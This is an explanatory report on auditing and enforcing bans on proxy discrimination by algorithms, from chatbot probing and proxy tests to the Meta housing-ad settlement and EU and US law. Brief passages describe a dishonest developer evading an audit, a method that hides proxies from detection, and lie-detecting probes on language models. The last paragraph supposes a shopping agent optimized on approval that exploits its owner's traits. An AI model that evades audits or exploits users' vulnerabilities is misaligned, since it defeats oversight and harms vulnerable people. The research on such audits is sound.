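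A difference between paired replies isn't always a fault, since a teenager and a pensioner may need different advice about medicine. Similar replies can also hide a fault. In the experiment with gullible users described earlier, the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful. An auditor who wrote "I am gullible" in one prompt of each pair might see good behavior that real gullible users would not get, because they don't announce that they are gullible. A better test would vary the kind of remarks such users actually make.

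The auditor could also ask the chatbot to guess the user's traits. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), researchers had Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, guess people's traits from their conversations. It scored 50.5 on age, slightly worse than the 52.8 it would have got by always naming the most common age group. It beat that kind of baseline only on gender and English proficiency. But a poor guess doesn't rule out that a model is using a trait, because its answers don't always match the information it holds internally.

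Indirect questions may reveal more. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes 400 two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron the user should eat each day. A model that consistently picks the answer for women is treating the user as a woman, even if it never states the user's gender. An auditor studying gambling could similarly hold different conversations with a chatbot, end each by asking it to suggest a sensible monthly deposit limit "for me", and compare the suggestions.

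### Comparing who got what

If the site hands over its records, an auditor who knows which users are in distress can compare how often they and other users get a bonus. At the betting site, the model that uses the hour of deposit sends a bonus to 60% of users in distress and 4% of the others.

A gap like that shows that the site treats the groups differently in practice, but not why. The site might say that it rewards night-time customers whoever they are, and ask the auditor to compare only users who deposit at similar hours. The gap would then disappear, because all 96 night-time depositors get a bonus and none of the other 904 users do. But this comparison hides the proxy by holding the hour constant. An auditor should adjust only for factors that the law accepts as good reasons for making an offer.

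Equal rates don't prove that a system ignores a forbidden trait, either. Datta and colleagues point out that rates will be equal both for a retailer that chooses its advertisements from purchases unrelated to pregnancy and for the retailer described earlier, which disguises its targeting of pregnant customers. The auditor has to look inside the model to tell them apart.

Comparing the model's scores instead of its decisions can also mislead an auditor, because a small gap in scores can produce a large gap in offers. For example, a user with a predicted uplift of 5.10 pounds gets the 5-pound bonus, but a user with a predicted uplift of 4.90 pounds doesn't.

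How many people does the auditor need? If r₁ and r₂ are the true offer rates in two equally large groups, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

With that many, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For 60% against 4%, the formula gives only seven people per group. Smaller gaps need far more:

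| Offer rate, not in distress | Offer rate, in distress | People needed in each group | Random users needed if 10% are in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 197 | About 1,300 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 | About 4,300 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,839 | About 22,700 |

A site with 1,000 users could therefore offer bonuses to 20% of people in distress and 10% of everyone else, and an auditor who checked one round of offers might well miss the difference. Wrong labels make the difference harder to detect. If only half of the people labeled as in distress really were, the auditor would measure a rate of about 15% instead of 20% for that group, and would need 683 people per group instead of 197.

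More data usually helps an auditor more than a closer look at the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, varying how many queries the auditor could make and how much of each classifier the auditor could see. In most cases, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error in the estimated gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a gap between groups is a difference in the system's outputs.

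All of this assumes that the records are true. In a second simulation, Goyal and colleagues had a dishonest developer answer some queries with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions spotted the false answers no better than chance, scoring about 0.50 however much data was available. On average, seeing the model's raw scores added 0.08, seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial system. But the results suggest that a regulator mostly needs more records if it trusts the ones it has, and needs access to the model if it doubts the company's honesty.

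### Upstart's test for proxies

An auditor with user records and trait labels can also look for proxies in the data without running the model. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) describes one such test. Sharma works for Upstart, an American company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test divides the values of one feature into regions, such as hours of the day, and finds the region with the highest share of people from a particular group. It flags the feature as a proxy if that share reaches

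T = B × p / (1 − p + B × p)

Here p is the group's share of all the records, and B is the strength of evidence the company requires, meaning that members of the group must be at least B times as likely as other people to fall in that region. A fixed cutoff would require stronger evidence for smaller groups. For example, if every feature needed a region where 95% of people belonged to the group, B would be 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

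At the betting site, p is 0.10, and 62.5% of the people who deposit after 2 a.m. are in distress. With B set at 19, the level Sharma uses as an illustration, the threshold is 0.679, so the hour of deposit passes. With B at 10, the threshold is 0.526 and the test flags it. (Sharma advises using the low end of the uncertainty range rather than the raw share. With 96 people, that is about 0.54, which is still above 0.526.)

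The hour's strength of evidence is 15, because 60% of users in distress deposit that late and 4% of the others do. The hour would therefore pass if a site set the threshold, B, at 16, but fail if it set B at 14. Sharma leaves the choice to the company and suggests using features it already considers acceptable, such as credit scores, as reference points. That is convenient for a lender, but a regulator that adopted the test should set B itself.

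The test also checks only one feature at a time, which Sharma acknowledges as a limit. The betting site shows how much this matters:

| Sign | Users with the sign | Share in distress | Strength of evidence | Flagged at B = 10? | Flagged at B = 19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits after 2 a.m. | 96 | 62.5% | 15 | Yes | No |
| Deposits again soon after a loss | 95 | 52.6% | 10 | Borderline | No |
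| Both | About 32 | 94% | 150 | Yes, if tested | Yes, if tested |

At B = 19, each feature passes on its own, but a model with both can pick out a group in which almost everyone is in distress.

The test has an advantage over measures that average across everyone. Sharma created an artificial feature in which members of the group were concentrated in one narrow band of values. This feature scored 0.78 on the new test, close to the 0.81 for a feature that rose steadily with group membership. The ranking score described earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.52 for the narrow band and 0.91 for the steady feature. An auditor who relied on that score would have missed the narrow band, even though a flexible model could find and use it.

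On a well-known set of American census records, with B at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, "wife" for being female, and several countries of birth for race. It flagged no proxies for being white. White people make up 85.5% of the records, so a region would have to be 99.1% white to be flagged.

Sharma's second proposal is for companies that don't want to delete a flagged feature. A "feature adjuster" adds a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other features, so that no region contains such a high share of the group. It learns the correction by minimizing

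the highest group share in any region + λ × the size of the corrections

A smaller λ allows larger corrections and hides more. The adjuster needs group labels during training, but not when the company uses the finished model.

In tests on artificial data, the adjuster reduced the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed. When a feature had been a strong predictor, its adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the original had added. In Californian census data, education was a weak proxy for one racial category and was flagged only because Sharma set B at 3. At three settings, one version of the adjuster kept 51% to 89% of education's contribution to predicting income. That contribution was small, since removing education lowered the model's score only from 0.896 to 0.887.

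The adjuster calculates its correction from features that the final model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original value. These tests don't rule that out. The adjuster would also be of little use to the betting site, where the hour predicts spending only because it indicates distress. Any useful information left in the adjusted hour would be information about distress.

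### Looking inside the model

A feature can reveal a trait without affecting any decision, so an auditor also needs to know whether the model relies on that feature. The influence measure described earlier can test this by shuffling the feature's values among users and counting how many decisions change. Shuffling the hour of deposit changed about 17% of decisions. Together with the share of night-time depositors in distress, this is strong evidence that the model uses the hour as a proxy for distress.

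The shuffle can miss a feature that has a near-duplicate. Suppose the model also receives each user's log-in times, and sends a bonus only to people whose deposit and log-in times average to late at night. Shuffling only one of the two features may change few decisions, even though the model depends heavily on the pair. An auditor should shuffle related features together as well as separately.

Sonna and Grastien's method finds a set of features that was enough to produce a particular decision. It drops a person's features one at a time and keeps only those whose absence could change the result. If everyone who shares the remaining features has the same protected trait, the decision depended on a proxy. Dropping the features in a different order can give a different explanation for the same decision. A company could show the auditor the most innocent-looking explanation, so the auditor needs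 to check them all.

Language models take text as input, so there is usually no column of trait values for an auditor to shuffle. Researchers often use a probe instead, a small model trained to predict something from a larger model's activations, which are the numbers the larger model computes while processing text. If a probe can predict from a chatbot's activations whether a user is in debt, the activations contain that information in some form.

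It is easy to read too much into a probe's score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with two other numbers. The floor is how well simple information, such as the words in the conversation, predicts the trait without the chatbot. The ceiling is how well anything could predict it from the full input. The useful figure is

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe for debt stress scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.80. If word counts alone score 0.55, the probe has recovered a fifth of what the chatbot could have added. If word counts alone score 0.20, the probe has recovered two-thirds.

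Garg re-examined four influential studies this way, including one that had found users' demographics in a chatbot's activations. Probes for age, gender, education and social class mostly predicted these traits no better than word counts did, which weakens the claim that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. A chatbot could still be using a forbidden trait, because if a user's words reveal the trait that easily, the chatbot can respond to those words.

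Probes can also fail on people unlike those who supplied the training examples. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by language models. The probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and extra training data often lowered that average. A probe trained on actors pretending to be desperate for money might miss people who really are desperate.

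To show that a chatbot uses a forbidden trait, an auditor has to change something and observe the effect. One way is to find the activations that carry the trait, alter them, and see whether the chatbot's offers or advice change. If they do, the chatbot was using the trait, unless the alteration also damaged something else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a related method, which traces a model's guess about its user back to individual neurons. In one case, the model read that a user liked going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, then had to fill in the user's gender on a form. The researchers call their data "relatively contrived" because they forced the model to state a guess. If a chatbot only changes its tone, there is no stated guess to trace.

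### Retraining without the suspect features

An auditor who has the training data and code can rebuild the model without a suspect feature. The betting site's model, for example, might use both the hour and repeat deposits. If removing the hour reduces the number of users in distress who get a bonus from 80 to 50, the hour was helping to identify them. But if the number stays at 80, the original model may still have used the hour, since the new one might use log-in times instead.

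To deal with part of this problem, Ceccon and colleagues remove the feature most closely related to the trait, then the next, and so on, training models as they go. An auditor could do the same and watch when the gap between groups closes. The researchers also train each model ten times from different random starting points, because the same data can produce slightly different models. If removing a feature changes the results by less than those ten versions differ, the change means little.

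Adding the trait to the model's inputs is a more informative experiment. If the hour no longer improves the model's predictions once distress is also an input, the hour was only a sign of distress. Few outsiders can run either experiment, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access to source code, training data and internal evaluation results as "highly limited" at present, and large language models are usually too expensive to retrain from scratch for an audit.

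### Finding out who has the trait

Most of these tests require labels, which companies often lack. American lenders generally don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surname and address. The method starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to a group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with the surname belong to the group, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 0.3% of the group's members and 0.1% of everyone else. The odds rise from one to one to three to one, so the estimate is 75%.

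Such estimates understate the differences an auditor is looking for. In Sharma's example, 95% of the people in a region belong to a group that makes up half the population. If the method assigns every member of the group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, the group appears to make up 86% of the region rather than 95%, so a real proxy can pass the test.

The same would happen at the betting site. Suppose it estimated distress with a method that gives users in distress an average score of 0.55 and others 0.05. The estimated share of night-time depositors in distress would then be 36% instead of 62.5%. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to match. At B = 10, the threshold falls from 0.526 to 0.313, and the test flags the hour again.

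The site would need true labels for some users to measure those two averages. The remedy also fails if the estimate depends on the feature under test. An auditor can't use race estimates based on addresses to check whether ZIP codes are a proxy for race, or distress estimates based on late-night deposits to check whether the hour is a proxy for distress.

An auditor can also recruit volunteers who state their own traits and share what a company shows them, as the 132 Facebook users in the study of scam advertisements did. This captures real users' experiences without the company's permission. But in a panel of 132 people from the betting site, only about 13 would be in distress. That is enough to detect a gap as large as 60% versus 4%, but not 20% versus 10%. People in serious trouble may also be less willing to join or to admit their situation. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), which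 inferred sensitive traits from Reddit comments, lists its reliance on self-reported traits as a weakness.

A trusted third party can keep the labels away from the company. For example, a gambling charity could hold a list of people who agreed to take part, receive the site's record of who got bonuses, and publish only the totals for each group, so that the site never learns who is on the list. This is probably the best arrangement for a sensitive trait, but it depends on the site providing honest records.

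### What the AI Act permits

In the EU, a company that wants to check its system for bias against people with a certain illness or religion has to process data that the law normally bars it from using. The AI Act originally made an exception only for companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers the users of high-risk systems and the suppliers and users of all other AI systems and models.

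The EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January that such processing should remain strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text requires this. For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company has to meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough;
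- the company limits reuse of the data and protects them, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

Read literally, the fourth condition bars a company that relies on Article 4a from giving its labels to an outside auditor or a trusted third party. The auditor could write the test and let the company run it, but would then have to trust the company's results. The charity in the example above avoids the problem by collecting the labels itself, with people's explicit consent, so the site has no sensitive labels to hand over.

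Deleting the labels also makes it hard to repeat an audit. A model that passes this year may learn a new proxy next year, and the company may then have to collect the labels again.

Article 4a covers only the EU's special categories of data. It could apply to gambling disorder, which is a health condition. But the article doesn't define bias, and a site might argue that sending someone extra bonuses isn't bias against them. Debt and bereavement aren't special categories, so a company needs no exception to check for their use, but it still has to follow ordinary data protection rules.

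The article also explicitly creates no duty to check systems that aren't high-risk, which probably include the betting site's. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, Article 4a mainly helps companies that already want to check their systems.

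### Labeling grief and debt stress

An auditor can use the same label for race or sex for years because these rarely change, but a label for grief or debt stress needs a date because these can pass. Suppose an auditor surveys the betting site's users in January, finds 100 in distress and examines their bonuses three months later. If spells of distress last three months on average and people are equally likely to recover in any week, only about 37 of the 100 will still be in the same spell. Even if the site is still sending bonuses to 60% of users in distress, the auditor would find a rate of only about 25% among the 100.

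Short, repeated surveys would fix much of this. Every two weeks, the auditor could ask a random sample of users whether they had missed a bill or lost someone close to them since the last survey, and compare their answers with the offers they received in those two weeks. This costs more than a single survey, and the people under the most strain are probably the most likely to stop answering.

Labels can also come from later events. In Britain, people can use GAMSTOP to block themselves from all licensed gambling websites. An auditor could take users who signed up in June, with their permission, and count the bonuses a site gave them from March to May. This group would leave out people who never ask for help. The cause would also be hard to determine, because many bonuses before June might mean that the site had noticed the users' distress or that the bonuses had caused it. Either finding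 would matter to a regulator, but only the first would show that the site used a forbidden trait.

Even later events do little to help an auditor detect the use of grief. Linking public death records to bereaved customers would require a map of every customer's family, which is more intrusive than most of what the betting site does. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a ban on using grief unless the company had recorded doing so. A ban on ranking customers by how strongly they are likely to respond would be easier to enforce, because an auditor with access to the site's code can check for such a ranking without knowing anything about the customers' lives.

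## Who enforces such bans, and with what results?

Government agencies enforce most bans on using a trait, although some laws also let customers sue. Outsiders can rarely see what a company changed and whether the change worked. The best-documented case is a 2022 settlement between the US government and Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook, which included numerical targets and an outside reviewer.

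### The Meta housing settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled the same day. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the federal government had never before challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists alleged discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The government also alleged that the algorithms used to select who saw housing ads relied partly on protected traits.

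Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Act, but the changes to its software mattered more. For housing ads, it dropped the modified lookalike tool that had turned a list of women into an audience that was 91% women. It agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits. It also built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct the skew that arises after an advertiser chooses an audience.

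VRS compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who sees this particular ad. If E is a demographic group's share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, and D is its share of this ad's impressions, then

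variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|

where the sum runs over the groups. If women have a 50% share among eligible users but receive 60% of the ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. Roughly a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

VRS closes the gap by changing bids. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an auction in which an ad's score is

bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality of the ad

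The estimated response can skew delivery even if the advertiser is neutral, so VRS raises or lowers the bid to compensate. The software that chooses between raising and lowering it receives an embedding of the person and the latest measured variance, but not the person's race or sex. It has learned from past ads which adjustment is likely to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this works, the result is the same as if Meta had used the traits directly. Meta is correcting a skew with the same kind of proxy that can cause one, which a strict ban on proxies would have prohibited.

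### The targets and the reviewer

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023 in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The targets required a certain share of housing ads to stay below a variance of 10%, and a smaller share to stay below 5%, rather than requiring every ad to reach a balanced audience. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023), they tightened between April and December 2023.

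The table shows what share of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to meet each limit, and what share did. The results come from two reports by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that Meta proposed as reviewer and the Justice Department accepted.

| Limit on variance | First target (April 2023) | First result | Final target (December 2023) | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
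| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that the firm's calculations matched Meta's exactly. The match offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse worked from totals for each ad that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual users, so it invented some to test Meta's method.

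Guidehouse also made six observations about possible sources of error. For example, Meta estimated race from surname and location, and the results were sensitive to the probability threshold it used to count a person as belonging to a race. Meta also excluded some impressions, such as those in areas with too few residents for a reliable estimate. Guidehouse concluded that none of these issues was large enough to change the outcome.

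### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, for $20 and 24 hours each time, and declared one copy a housing ad to switch VRS on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because running an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

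Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was lower even without VRS, at below 5% in 15 of 18 ads. These figures probably make VRS look somewhat better than it is. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads with VRS on, which makes those ads look close to the baseline.

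But VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Researchers call this "leveling down", because the groups become more equal without either being better off. This is a poor result for a housing ad, which people benefit from seeing, but it would be a good one for a betting bonus. A regulator who adapted this settlement for gambling would therefore need to change what counts as success.

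Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the terms. The targets are based on impressions rather than people, so if the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Small ads also count as much as large ones, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of ads, which received 79% of all impressions in a sample of about 33,000 political ads. The researchers didn't show that Meta had done this.

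*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on that research, adds that VRS covers only race and sex. The complaint had listed seven grounds, including disability and national origin.

When the researchers split an ad's budget between groups instead of adjusting its bids, they reached more people in every group for less money than VRS did.

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which it had no binding targets. The hair product ad's audience was about 43% to 44% Black when the researchers declared it as a housing ad and 55% to 60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit ad, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. This was one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the legal target had much more effect than the voluntary promise.

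### After June 2026

Court oversight of Meta lasted until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's public page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists reviews only up to August 2024, so it doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting the targets in the last 22 months of oversight.

Some related rules have remained in place since the agreement ended. ConductAtlas' *Special Ad Category Self-Identification* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that on 9 July Meta still required US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads. That declaration triggered VRS, but the requirement doesn't prove that VRS still runs. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but Meta could now weaken or switch off VRS without breaching the settlement. VRS's weaker performance on job and credit ads is a reason to expect some decline.

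Meta had also planned to restrict the customer lists that advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products can upload, but it dropped the plan, according to its *Version 22.0* notes for developers. When the people on a list share a trait, the audience built from it can share that trait too, as the experiments with voter lists showed.

### European cases on sensitive data

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In March 2024, after the campaign groups' complaint, the Commission formally asked LinkedIn how it complied with the ban on using sensitive data. In response, LinkedIn withdrew targeting by group membership that June, and the Commission did not fine it. Because there was no ruling on when group membership reveals a sensitive trait, other companies learned little about what the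 law requires.

Outsiders can find such cases through the public archive of advertisements that the DSA requires large platforms to keep, which includes the main targeting criteria. In July 2025, campaign groups used evidence from X's archive to accuse it of letting advertisers target or exclude people using terms linked to politics, religion, health and sexual orientation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because the archive was inadequate, though not for the targeting itself. Even a good archive lists only the criteria an advertiser chose, not traits that X's own software inferred when it delivered the ad.

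The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities took effect in February 2025, but national authorities could not fine companies for breaking it until that August, and none had announced a fine by the end of the year. The first authority to bring a case will have to prove that all of the ban's conditions are met, with no earlier decisions to follow.

### The Earnest settlement in Massachusetts

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate of the college an applicant attended, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The settlement, reached without a court ruling on the allegations, required written policies, regular testing and reports to her office.

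A college's default rate is a typical proxy because it correlates with both repayment and race. The state didn't allege that Earnest had chosen it to exclude anyone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its rules in July 2026, and its reading of federal law would now leave such a case to the states.

### Fines, cure periods and deleted models

The penalties for using a forbidden input vary enormously:

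| Law | Who can act | Main penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act, as applied to Meta in 2022 | Federal government | $115,054 and changes to the software |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Mostly national authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Commission, in large cross-border cases | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Maryland's food pricing law | Attorney general | Civil action, but only after 45 days to correct the violation |
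| Connecticut's pricing law | Attorney general | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
| New Jersey's grocery pricing law | Attorney general and customers | Injunctions, damages and, in private suits, triple damages |

In other cross-border cases under the Digital Fairness Act, each country would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the affected countries, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

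A high maximum fine may not deter a company that profits mainly from vulnerable customers. If the betting site sends its bonus to the 100 users in distress every week, it gains 182,000 pounds a year. The AI Act applies the higher of its two limits to large companies but the lower to small ones, so if the site's annual turnover is 1 million pounds, it risks a fine of at most 70,000 pounds. It would therefore profit from breaking the law even if it were certain to be fined.

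Maryland's 45-day cure period would be even weaker if it applied to the site. The site could keep its earlier earnings, make about 22,500 pounds more after receiving notice, and then stop. It would owe nothing unless correcting the violation meant refunding customers. A cure period makes more sense for an honest mistake on a notice than for a system that earns money every day until someone detects it.

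A regulator can also order a company to delete its model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had illegally collected data from children through its weight-loss app Kurbo. WW paid 1.5 million dollars and had to delete both the data and any algorithms built with them. Such an order goes further than a fine because the company loses what it learned from the data. But the betting site collected its deposit records lawfully, so it could retrain a deleted model on them within days. To prevent that, an order would also have to make the site delete the results of its bonus experiments and bar it from repeating them.

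Meta's 2022 civil penalty in the housing case was tiny compared with what states have since won from it on other grounds. Deese (2026) reports in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* that Meta agreed in August to pay up to 17.1 billion dollars, about 150,000 times the 2022 penalty, and to overhaul Facebook and Instagram. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes claims that Meta used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people and misled the public. Those claims concerned what the platforms did to children, so the states didn't have to show which facts about each child the software had used.

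### Who can prove a loss?

Private suits let people act when an attorney general won't, but a customer normally has to show what the violation cost them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate a shopper's loss under New Jersey's law.

Suppose a store uses personal data to charge three customers $4, $5 and $6 for the same coffee, and would have charged everyone $4.80 without the data. The customer who paid $6 lost $2 compared with the lowest price, $1 compared with the average, or $1.20 compared with the price without the data. The last figure fits the purpose of the law best, but only the store can calculate it. The customer who paid $4 has no loss by any measure, although the store used that person's data too.

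A customer who loses 2 dollars would recover only 6 dollars even if damages were tripled, so a lawsuit makes sense mainly if many customers join it. They would first have to discover that they paid different prices, which receipts don't show. A legislature could help by requiring sellers to keep a record of every personalized offer and by setting minimum damages for each violation. Illinois's biometric data law, for example, sets damages of at least 1,000 dollars for a negligent violation.

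A gambler's loss is harder to show, because it is the extra money lost because of the bonus, and the gambler can't observe that amount. But in the betting site's own experiments, it averaged 40 pounds for a user in distress. A court could use that average as evidence of damage, so sellers should have to keep records of their experiments as well as their offers.

People who never receive an offer are in the worst position to enforce a ban. A renter whom Facebook's software passes over doesn't know the advertisement existed, so public agencies, or groups that run test ads, will have to bring most of those cases.

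### The federal retreat and the states' response

In the United States, federal agencies are increasingly unwilling to bring disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. The FTC enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) against many lenders that aren't banks, including online lenders that rely heavily on automated models.

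Federal agencies can still act against intentional discrimination. Part of the complaint against Meta would survive this change because it alleged that the software used sex and race data directly. If a company deleted those fields and its model used other data as substitutes, the government would have little to allege.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts over three changes to Regulation B (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The changes remove the effects test, limit special credit programs, and narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. That ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods when they placed branches or advertised. Narrowing it matters for software that chooses who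 sees a loan offer, because someone who never sees the offer can't be refused the loan.

If the plaintiffs win, the old rules could return, but the ruling would not require the CFPB or the FTC to enforce them. In practice, a win would mainly help borrowers and groups that sue lenders themselves, which ECOA allows.

States are taking over some of the enforcement. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported in September that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing. Massachusetts had already investigated a model used by the lender Earnest. But state enforcement makes protection depend on where a borrower lives, and a state with a small legal staff may struggle to examine a national lender's software.

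### Shoppers' agents that withhold the data

If enforcement is this difficult, customers might do better to keep their data from sellers. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that AI agents could do this for them. An agent would browse through its own account, pay with a single-use card and have the goods sent to a parcel locker. The seller would see a purchase but not the buyer's name, history, location or likely race, so it couldn't base the price on them. The agent would also withhold a trait's proxies, which remain in the seller's data when only the trait itself is deleted.

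Mukherjee and Chang argue that this would also destroy the evidence that discrimination law needs. A plaintiff who claims disparate treatment usually has to find a similar customer outside her group whom the seller treated better, but all the customers would look alike. A disparate impact claim requires comparing outcomes between groups, and the seller would have no groups. American courts also dismiss complaints that lack specific facts, so a plaintiff might never get to demand the seller's records.

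The missing proof matters less if the seller can't tell customers apart, because then it can't treat them differently on purpose. It could still harm a group through a uniform rule, for example by charging more for delivery to lockers in certain neighborhoods. A partial solution, which the paper doesn't mention, is to have customers hold the evidence instead of the seller. Each agent could keep a record of the offers it received, and customers could give those records, along with their own traits, to a trusted third party.

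Access is a more serious problem. Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthier and more technically skilled people to get good agents first, which would leave sellers to concentrate on everyone else. They suggest public provision or subsidies, as with legal aid. Retailers also have good reason to refuse anonymous agents, because they would lose customer profiles and the extra profit from personalized prices. American law presumably lets them refuse. The paper compares a demand for identification with the pass laws that once required free Black Americans to carry papers. That comparison is strained for a grocery order, but a legislature could still bar large retailers from turning agents away.

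Agents would do little to help the 100 gamblers. Licensed betting sites and lenders have to know who their customers are. If an agent placed bets whenever its owner asked, the site would still record a deposit at 3 a.m. and another minutes after a loss. If the agent hid everything, the site would go back to sending its 5-pound bonus to all 1,000 users.

The agent would also have more information about its owner's debts, illnesses and habits than any shop does. If the company that runs it earns commission on sales or trains it on users' approval, the agent becomes a behavior-optimizing system with access to every trait it withholds from others. A ban on these inputs would have to cover the agent's provider as well as the seller.
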